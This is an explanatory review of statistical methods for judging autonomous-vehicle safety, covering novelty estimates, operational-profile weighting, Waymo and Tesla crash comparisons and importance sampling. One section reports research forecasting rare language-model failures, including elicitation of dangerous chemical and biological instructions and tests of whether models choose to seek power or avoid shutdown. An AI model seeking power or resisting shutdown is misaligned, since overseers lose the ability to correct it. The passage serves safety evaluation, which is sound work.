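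The fuzzer found no crashes. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the Good–Turing estimate is then also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because any such input would have to be of a new kind. After 24 hours, the estimate was 0.8 in a million. The 3/n rule gives a tighter bound of 0.024 in a million from the same 124.8 million inputs. The Good–Turing figure is higher because it counts every new path as a possible crash, so it is more useful for measuring novelty than for bounding failures.

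Böhme also used the counts to predict how many new kinds further testing would find. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen kinds, then:

new kinds in the next m inputs ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

In the robotaxi example, this predicts about 50 new kinds in the first day's 50,000 encounters. That is fewer than the 60 encounters with new kinds because the cars will meet some of those kinds more than once.

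In Böhme's tests on libjpeg-turbo, predictions of the share of program statements executed were within one percentage point of the actual figure in eight of 11 cases. The largest error came ten minutes into the run, when the formula predicted that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3% because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the code. Statisticians normally advise extrapolating only until the sample has doubled, which would take the robotaxi fleet two days.

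### When to stop recording traffic

A developer can plot the number of different kinds found against the amount of data collected. If this *saturation curve* flattens, more data of the same sort will probably reveal few new kinds. Hartjen and colleagues applied this method to recorded traffic by counting the different sequences of vehicle manoeuvres. De Gelder and colleagues object that nobody knows the total number of sequences, so the count cannot be converted to a percentage. Chao1 could estimate the total, but the resulting percentage would be a maximum, as it was for the fuzzer.

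Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, based a stopping rule on the *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to complete a set. The developer sorts recorded traffic into scenario types and calculates how often each occurs, then adds one imaginary unseen type and chooses its probability. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to estimate how many scenarios the developer needs for a 99% chance of completing the set. If the developer has recorded more than that without seeing a new type, it can stop recording.

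| Known types | Unseen type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
| Motorway, 45 types | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
| City, 6 types | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| City, 30 types | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |

Only the six-type city distribution comes from real traffic data. Hauer and colleagues made up the other three. For the 45-type motorway set, they assumed the developer had collected 50,000 scenarios, enough to look for an unseen type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 100,000.

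When the imaginary type is the rarest, the number of known types has little effect, and the number of scenarios needed is close to 4.6 divided by the imaginary type's probability. This is the 99% confidence version of the 3/n rule. Two figures in the last column are about 11% higher than this, for no obvious reason. The 30-type city set needs more scenarios in the first two columns because it includes known types as rare as 1 in 10,000, which must also appear.

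Hauer and colleagues interpreted the motorway result as a 99% probability that no type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more remained unseen. The calculation supports the weaker conclusion that 50,000 scenarios would probably have included any one such type. If there were 100 types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the developer would still have about an even chance of missing at least one.

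### Many rare kinds

Suppose a test fleet encounters a *surprise*, a dangerous situation its developers did not anticipate, once every 1,000 miles. The surprises might be of 100 equally rare kinds or of a million. Either way, the fleet will encounter about 1,000 surprises in a million miles, but the developers will learn very different amounts from them.

| After a million miles | 100 kinds | A million kinds |
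|---|---|---|
| Average times the fleet has met each kind | 10 | 0.001 |
| Share of kinds still unseen | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Miles between surprises if developers fix every kind seen | about 22 million | 1,001 |

This is a scaled-down version of an argument in Philip Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Koopman assumed one surprise per million miles and a billion miles of testing, which gives about 1,000 surprises. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, testers would see each about ten times. If there were 100,000 kinds, they would see 1% of them, and fixing those would lengthen the average gap between surprises only to 1.01 million miles.

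A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when rare events are so numerous that together they matter. If road surprises are heavy-tailed, a developer might never reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them, according to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). The vehicle would also have to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe. However, Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and his slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

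The surprise rate is the same in both columns of the table, so it cannot show which one applies, but counting repeats can. With 100 kinds, almost every surprise would be a repeat of an earlier one, whereas with a million kinds almost none would be.

Real cases probably lie between these extremes, where the counts are less decisive. If all kinds in the earlier robotaxi log are equally rare, encounters with new kinds will fall from 60 a day to about four after a week. But 75 of the 120 kinds seen once could belong to a group of 10,000 kinds that each turn up once in 13 million encounters. The rest of the 120, and all 45 kinds seen twice, could be fairly common. The counts so far would be the same, but the fleet would still encounter new kinds about 37 times a day after a week.

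*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends that developers track the rate of surprises over time, as software engineers have long done with bugs. A developer whose test cars encounter a surprise every hour should expect about the same rate just after launch. The count should include only events that reveal gaps in what the developers knew or specified, so it excludes a safety driver's takeover caused by an ordinary programming error. Developers also have to investigate near misses and odd but harmless behaviour, because these may turn out to be surprises.

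### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

The same problem arises with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers typically test them on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To address this, OpenAI's deployment simulation tests models on queries that resemble real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation cannot measure very rare behaviours precisely.

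In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one if repeated. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's *elicitation probability*, p, which shows how close the query comes to causing a failure, even if the test contains no failures.

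They then look at how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) suggests that for large n:

ln(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a p of about 1 in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will have a p of about 1 in 10.

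They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

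They also forecast how common highly dangerous queries would be when the test contained none. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of about six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 2,000. Separately, they used multiple-choice questions to forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off under 100,000 different sets of instructions. These forecasts were also more accurate than the simpler method's, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

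These results cover deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a million-fold extrapolation. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers change their queries when earlier ones fail.

Searching directly for dangerous queries avoids extrapolation, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by covering the wrong queries. A vehicle developer could try their extrapolation method by simulating each scenario many times with small variations and recording how often the car fails. The result would depend on how realistic the variations were.

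### Limits of the estimates

Like coverage figures, the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates depend on how analysts define a kind. If they merged the 120 kinds seen once into 60 broader kinds, each seen twice, both estimates would fall to zero. If they treated every combination of place, time and vehicle as a separate kind, every encounter would be unique and the estimated chance of novelty would be 100%. A fixed list of types can also hide new kinds. Hauer and colleagues noted that other researchers had created the six types in the city distribution they used by hand and assigned all the data to them, which made it impossible to discover a seventh.

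Encounters also come in clusters, like the storm failures described earlier. If 30 robotaxis drive into the same flood, floods will count as familiar in the Good–Turing formula after a single event. Analysts can reduce this problem by counting the days on which each kind of encounter occurred, so that the flood counts once. Clusters also create a practical difficulty, since a power outage could confuse many robotaxis at once and overwhelm the remote staff who help them, as Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

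All the estimates assume that future encounters will resemble past ones. Hauer and colleagues gave the example of a developer who collects data only in flat country, and whose record, however long, is unlikely to include the scenarios found in mountains. Conditions also change in places where the fleet has already driven, as new vehicles, road layouts and habits appear. A rising rate of surprises may therefore reflect changed conditions rather than worse software.

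Finally, the Good–Turing estimate does not account for severity. It gives a new kind of litter the same weight as a new kind of collision risk. At 60 encounters with new kinds a day, the robotaxi fleet would have a potentially fatal one about every 17 days if one in 1,000 could kill someone. Developers could not estimate that fraction from the log, because the 120 kinds seen once would probably include none that dangerous. Koopman compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a million tickets, which would probably not include a grand prize. To estimate the danger, developers need separate evidence of how the vehicle behaves when it meets something unfamiliar, for example from tests that deliberately put unknown objects in its path.

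## Weighting experience to match the conditions of use

A fleet can meet every kind of situation, but in the wrong proportions. In 2016, engineers on a system-safety mailing list discussed Kalra and Paddock's report. One calculated that 100 driverless cars could drive about a million miles in a year, enough to show that they crashed no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions". Test records rarely meet that requirement, so analysts have to adjust them.

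The adjustment is simple when the system has failed often enough in each condition class to measure its failure rate there. The analyst weights the failure rate in each class by that class's share of use, as in the earlier example of the two cities.

Safety records are harder to adjust because a good system may not have failed in any class of conditions. The weighted average of the observed failure rates is then zero whatever the weights, so the analyst has to weight the uncertainty about each class's rate instead.

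### A million miles that count as 50,000

Suppose a vehicle has driven a million miles without a failure, mostly on dry days, but its intended service will include much more rain and darkness.

| Condition class | Miles logged | Share of use | Miles logged ÷ share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 800,000 | 50% | 1,600,000 |
| Wet, day | 100,000 | 15% | 667,000 |
| Dry, night | 95,000 | 25% | 380,000 |
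| Wet, night | 5,000 | 10% | 50,000 |

If the conditions matched, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of three failures per million miles. Here each class may have its own failure rate. Let tᵢ be the miles logged in class i, pᵢ its share of use and λᵢ its unknown failure rate. The probability of a log with no failures is:

e^−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + λ₃t₃ + λ₄t₄)

At 95% confidence, a set of failure rates is compatible with the record if this probability is at least 5%. That requires:

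λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + λ₃t₃ + λ₄t₄ ≤ 3.0

The left-hand side is the average number of failures that a log of this kind would contain. The failure rate in use is p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + p₃λ₃ + p₄λ₄. The bound is the highest value of this rate for which the left-hand side is at most 3.0.

To find it, suppose the vehicle can fail in only one class.

| Only class with failures | Highest failure rate there, per million miles | Resulting failure rate in use, per million miles |
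|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Wet, day | 30 | 4.5 |
| Dry, night | 32 | 7.9 |
| Wet, night | 600 | 60 |

If the failures are spread over several classes, the result falls between these figures, so the largest is the upper bound. The vehicle could fail 60 times per million miles in service and still have a 5% chance of producing this failure-free record. This failure rate is about 30 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used.

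Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the general formula for systems that shut down nuclear reactors:

upper bound = 3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ/tᵢ

The bound is exact for continuous exposure, such as hours or miles, and slightly conservative for separate demands. The result is interpreted as a reduction in the number of relevant tests. In the example, wet nights have the smallest ratio of miles to share of use, 5,000/0.10, so the record is worth 50,000 matched miles: all 5,000 from wet nights, 12,500 from dry nights, 7,500 from wet days and 25,000 from dry days. The other 950,000 miles do not lower the bound.

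A simpler calculation, which weights a separate bound for each class by its share of use and adds the results, gives 74 per million. This is too high because it assumes that the vehicle was lucky in all four classes at once. Bishop and Povyakalo also reject an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which multiplies 3.0 by the sum of pᵢ²/tᵢ. It would give 9.6 per million here, less than a sixth of the correct bound.

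*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) offers a Bayesian alternative. It estimates the failure probability of a class with t tests and no failures as 1/(t + 2), then weights that estimate by the class's share of use. If each mile counts as a test, the estimate for the example is about 25 failures per million miles, and wet nights account for 81% of it. This is lower than 60 because the method averages over the possible failure rates instead of taking the highest one compatible with the record. The method also updates the estimate when monitoring shows that the operational profile has changed.

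The developer can lower the bound with relatively few extra miles by choosing which conditions to drive in next. Another million miles on dry days would leave it at 60, but 33,000 more failure-free miles on wet nights would bring it down to 7.9, the figure for dry nights. A total of 300,000 extra miles, divided suitably among the three thinly covered classes, would bring it down to three.

Bishop and Povyakalo recommend adding extra tests of rare classes in advance when each class's share of use is uncertain. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, of which only six belong to the rarest class. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the upper bound on the probability of failure rises from 0.1% to 4%. With 300 more tests of that class, the bound would rise only to 0.22%.

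### What the bound assumes

The formula works when the failure rate differs between classes, but within each class either the rate must be constant or the logged miles must be a fair sample of use. Suppose half of the wet-night driving in service will be on city streets, but the vehicle drove only 500 of its 5,000 wet-night miles there. Treating city streets on wet nights as a separate class, with 5% of use, lowers the ratio to 10,000 and raises the bound to 300 per million. Splitting a class can never lower the bound, and merging all four classes brings it back to three per million.

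A class with no logged miles has no bound. If 1% of the service will take place in snow and the vehicle has never driven in snow, the record is compatible with a failure on every snowy mile. The shares of use also have to be right. If wet nights make up 15% of use instead of 10%, the bound rises from 60 to 90.

The bound still depends on the assumptions behind the 3/n rule, including that failures are independent and the system does not change. These assumptions are most doubtful in the class that sets the bound. At 25 mph, 5,000 miles is only 200 hours of driving, which may come from a few rainy weeks.

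The log must also be detailed enough to divide into classes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log that records the software version and conditions for every decision, such as a junction with traffic lights on a dry day at 10–15 metres per second. It also finds that analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from data without enough detail about past failures, even when they try to use it cautiously.

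It can be hard to tell whether a system failed. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation. The same problem arises when a safety driver takes over on a wet night. If the reconstruction shows that the vehicle would have crashed, the record contains a failure, and the bound for that class alone rises by 58%.

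### Evidence that classes are similar

The bound of 60 holds however much more dangerous wet nights are than dry ones. A developer who can limit how much more dangerous they are gets a bound below 60.

| What the developer can show | Upper bound, failures per million miles |
|---|---|
| Nothing about wet nights | 60 |
| Wet nights have at most 10 times the failure rate of dry nights | 26 |
| Wet nights have at most 5 times the failure rate of dry nights | 19 |
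| Wet nights have at most the same failure rate as dry nights | 10 |
| All four classes have the same failure rate | 3 |

For the second row, let x be the failure rate on dry nights, so the rate on wet nights is at most 10x. At that limit, the log would contain 95,000x + 50,000x = 145,000x failures on average, and the failure rate in use would be 0.25x + 0.10 × 10x = 1.25x. Setting 145,000x to 3.0 gives an x of about 21 per million and a failure rate in use of about 26 per million.

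If there have been no crashes, the developer can compare the rates of more frequent events, such as hard braking. Suppose the vehicle braked hard 190 times on dry nights and 30 times on wet ones. Those are rates of two and six per thousand miles, a ratio of three, though the true ratio could be as high as about 4.4 because of chance variation. This would support the third row if crashes increase in the rain no more than hard braking does. They might increase much more, because the vehicle will not brake for a pedestrian that its camera fails to detect in the rain.

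Knowledge of how the software works can also help. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of the code will run in the new conditions. If two kinds of input run the same segments equally often, evidence from one carries over to the other. Like code coverage, this method suits conventional programs better than neural networks.

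### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same roads

Once a fleet has had enough crashes to measure its crash rate, the usual question is how that rate compares with the human one. Analysts can then leave the fleet's record as it is and adjust the human record to match. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, developed this approach at Waymo. The calculation for location is:

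adjusted human crash rate = sum over all areas of (share of the fleet's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2, the average human drivers would have with that mix of driving. If the fleet has four injury crashes per million miles, it looks a third worse than human drivers before this adjustment and 23% better after it.

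Fatal crash rates vary widely by place and road type. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways) were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston. Across 50 US urban areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways.

Crash rates also vary with the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, combined crash records with hourly traffic volumes for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Only 1.5% of human driving happens in those hours, compared with four times that share of Waymo's.

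The peer-reviewed study covers 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. Waymo also publishes regular updates, which adjust for location but not for the time of day. The latest update covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and includes Atlanta. Both the study and the update count every crash involving a Waymo vehicle, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | 127 million miles: difference from humans (95% interval) | 271.3 million miles: Waymo rate | 271.3 million miles: human rate | 271.3 million miles: difference |
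|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | −90% (−78% to −100%) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | −86% (−80% to −93%) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | −82% (−77% to −88%) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The rates are crashes per million miles. The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because a count of three is subject to chance variation, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

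The adjustments make Waymo's results look better, but its crash rate would still be lower than the human rate without them. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. An 82% reduction from the adjusted human rate is therefore a reduction of about 69% to 75% from the unadjusted one. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the latest reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

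The comparison does not cover everything Waymo's cars do or might do. It excludes freeways, where they have driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo does not give a separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference. The comparison also pools the miles from all of Waymo's software releases.

Excluding freeways matters because the reduction differs so much between types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, and freeways do not have intersections of that kind. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) provides human crash rates for freeways so that later studies can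 make a separate comparison.

### Independent checks on Waymo's figures

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same locations (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

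The results differed widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was relatively small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes over a longer period. Its cars seem to avoid a larger share of serious crashes than of minor ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study that found the same pattern, with an 80% reduction in injury crashes and a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes.

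The IIHS figure depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes would have been reported to the police. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes of automated vehicles in their data would have been reported to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* addresses the same uncertainty with a range of assumptions about which crashes are reportable, for both automated and human-driven vehicles. But it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show which group crashes less often.

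IIHS concluded that the driverless cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but considered the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

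People can also disagree about which human drivers to use for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with everybody on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, because it wants to measure the effect on current road safety. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber might prefer a comparison with ride-hailing drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made this comparison for San Francisco, using data on human-driven trips for Uber and other ride-hailing services. Waymo's crash rate in about a million driverless miles was lower than the human drivers' rate, while Cruise's was significantly higher. Both companies drove in the same city, so the difference also shows that one developer's record is weak evidence about another's system.

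### Tesla's comparisons

The first crash rates Tesla published for its driver-assistance systems show how much the type of road can matter. Tesla's quarterly reports compared cars using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under human supervision, with cars driven manually. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent for all cars.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) reweights Tesla's crash figures for Autopilot. The unadjusted crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot than without it. After adjustment for road type, it was 10% lower, and after further adjustment for drivers' ages, it was 11% higher. Tesla had not published the road types or ages behind its figures, so Goodall had to estimate them from other sources. His result is therefore weak evidence that Autopilot increased crash risk, but it shows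 that the original 43% was not a reliable measure of the system's benefit.

The difference is much larger in Tesla's figures for its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), where the major-collision rates quoted earlier for cars using the system and for the average US driver differ by a factor of eight. Road type alone probably does not explain this. If people drove equal distances on surface streets and freeways, and surface streets were 2.3 times as risky, the ratio Waymo found for fatal crashes, a car that stayed on freeways would have a crash rate 39% below average even if it were driven no better than other cars.

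Other differences add to the effect of road type, such as Teslas being newer than the average car. Waymo describes an insurance study in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than all human-driven vehicles and 86% fewer than recent models. These figures imply that recent models had roughly 14% fewer claims than human-driven vehicles overall. Tesla's comparison also depends on who uses the system, when they use it, and what counts as a major collision in each data set. Even if it were perfectly adjusted for all these differences, the comparison would support a claim only about supervised driving.

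### Testing dangerous situations more often

On real roads, a developer has to wait for most rare situations to occur. In simulation it can create them as often as it likes and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. If p(x) is the frequency of situation x in actual use and q(x) is its frequency in the tests, then after n runs:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the runs that failed

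Suppose that in 1 in 10,000 cut-ins on real roads, the other car leaves a gap of less than five metres. A developer simulates 10,000 cut-ins and makes half of them this close. The vehicle crashes in ten of the 5,000 close cut-ins and in none of the others. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in 5 million cut-ins. With cut-ins in their natural proportions, the developer would have needed about 50 million runs to see ten crashes, 5,000 times as many.

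Researchers demonstrated savings of this size a decade ago. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used recorded lane changes by human drivers to model the traffic around an automated vehicle. With importance sampling, estimating the crash rate took about 4,000 simulated miles instead of 47 million. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) reports a speed-up of five orders of magnitude for crashes, and one about 300 times smaller for near misses, which are more common.

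Both of these studies dealt with a single manoeuvre by one other vehicle. On a real road, many vehicles act over a long period, and there are too many possible sequences to choose the dangerous ones by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply. The surrounding vehicles otherwise behaved like the human drivers in recorded traffic, and the researchers weighted the result using the probabilities of the chosen moves.

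Dangerous moments are so rare that the network would have learned almost nothing from ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on a highway track and an urban track. They reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. At that rate, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

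These speed-ups apply to estimating a crash rate, and they depend on the developer correctly guessing which situations are dangerous. In the earlier example, an ordinary cut-in has a weight of about two, 10,000 times that of a close one, so a single crash in an ordinary cut-in would have raised the estimate from one in 5 million to about one in 5,000. None occurred in 5,000 runs, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that fewer than about one in 1,700 ordinary cut-ins end in a crash. The small estimate is therefore credible only if the developer has other evidence that the vehicle handles ordinary cut-ins safely, such as a long record on the road.

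### Errors in the frequencies and the simulator

The estimate also depends on accurate frequencies. If close cut-ins are three times as common in the city where the vehicle will work as in the recordings, its crash rate from them will be three times the estimate. More simulation cannot correct this error, because the frequency comes from recordings of real traffic. A developer with recordings of 40,000 cut-ins would expect to find about four close ones. With a count of four, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two and a half times the estimated frequency.

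The simulator can also be wrong. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet night when a pedestrian steps into the road. The vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the simulated sensors detect the pedestrian at 60 metres, the simulated vehicle stops with 10 metres to spare. If the real sensors detect the pedestrian only at 45 metres, the real vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second. The same 15-metre error would not matter if the simulated sensors detected the pedestrian at 100 metres and the real ones at 85, because the vehicle would stop in time either way. Importance sampling concentrates the tests on close calls, where small errors in the simulator change the result.

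In the car-following study, the estimate from importance sampling converged on the one from ordinary simulated driving. This agreement confirmed that the weighting was correct, but it could not reveal simulation errors, because both sets of runs used the same simulator.

A developer can check the simulator by staging the same scenario on a test track and in simulation, then comparing when the vehicle detected the hazard, how hard it braked and how much room was left. The developer can also replay events from its road logs to check whether the simulated vehicle behaves as the real one did. It can test the traffic model by comparing the gaps, speeds and near misses in simulated traffic with recordings of real traffic that it did not use to build the model.

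Replays become less reliable once the simulated vehicle does something different from the real one, because other road users would have reacted to the change. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have modelled such reactions for automated vehicles on public roads, but that the results depend on the model and may not be definitive. Feng and colleagues avoided part of the problem by testing a real car, with real braking and steering, among simulated vehicles. Those vehicles had no physical bodies for the car's sensors to detect, so the tests could not measure how well it would have seen them.

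The number of comparisons limits what these checks can prove. If a developer stages 59 wet-night scenarios on a track and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly, the upper confidence bound on its rate of wrong predictions is still 5%. Suppose the vehicle then passes all one million simulated runs of the same scenarios. The 3/n rule would put its failure rate below three in a million, but the track tests do not rule out that it would have failed in reality in as many as 50,000 of those runs.

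## Whether experience carries over to new software and new places

Suppose a robotaxi drives 1,000,000 miles without a failure, its developer updates the software, and it then drives another 20,000 miles without a failure. If all the miles count, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2.9 failures per million miles. If only the miles since the update count, the bound is 150 per million. Whether the earlier miles count depends on what the developer can show about the update. The same problem arises when the robotaxi moves to another city with the same software.

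*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes assessors for often treating old evidence as all or nothing. Replacing discarded evidence takes a long time even for the largest fleet. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in six months in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, or about 15 million a month, based on the difference between its total mileage up to December 2025 and up to June 2026. At that pace, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would take about 18 months, and Waymo could not change the software during that time.

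### Rules for reusing a record

Older industries have rules for deciding when a record of past use still counts. DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities use for aircraft software, calls such a record a *product service history* and lets it replace some of the usual evidence about the software's development. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, call a component with a good enough record *proven in use*. All three set conditions on similarity between the old and new uses, version control and reporting.

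| | Similarity of use | Configuration control | Failure reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | The old and new operating environments, and the functions used in them, must be comparable | The applicant must know which version produced the record and assess every change made during it | The applicant must show that users reported problems reliably, and must analyse those problems |
| IEC 61508 | The old conditions must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close | The record must belong to one specific configuration with clearly limited functions | Documents must show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough |
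| ISO 26262 | The component and its use must be identical or have a great deal in common | The component must be under change management, and the developer must assess the effect of any change | Field monitoring must catch incidents that could have compromised safety, even if they caused no harm |

For components with the strictest safety rating, ISO 26262 requires a record of about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. This figure comes from applying the 3/n rule to a target of one incident per billion hours, with 1.2 in place of 3 because the confidence level is 70%. A million cars with the same brake controller, each driven 400 hours a year, would reach it in three years. A robotaxi fleet averaging 25 mph would have to drive 30 billion miles, about 110 times Waymo's total.

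The other conditions are also hard to meet for a learned system that is updated often. Engineers who change one function of a conventional program can often trace which others depend on it, but it is much harder to show that retraining a neural network had only local effects. Similarity of use is hard to show because a small difference in operating conditions can matter a great deal. Software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket caused the loss of Ariane 5 on its first flight.

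Failure reporting is difficult because many of a learned system's errors cause no harm at the time. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement will usually drive past without incident. Even a log that records such errors may not distinguish between types of error. In an illustration by Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, raises two false alarms and misses two hazards. If the log records only that the monitor failed four times, the number of missed hazards could be anywhere from zero to four.

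Experience may carry over better for the parts of the system that do not change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a possible argument for counting miles across small updates. If a simple safety monitor without learned components prevents most accidents, the failure rate of the whole car might stay roughly constant while the learned driving software changes. But they call this only a first approximation, because new driving software exposes the monitor to different dangers.

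### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give partial weight to miles driven before the software or location changed. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify that much detail. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the part of their prior belief that they can justify. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any complete prior belief consistent with that part would produce.

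In the main example by Zhao and colleagues, the developer aims for a car with a fatality rate 1% that of human drivers. Before any road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, perhaps because engineers have thoroughly verified a simple safety monitor. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

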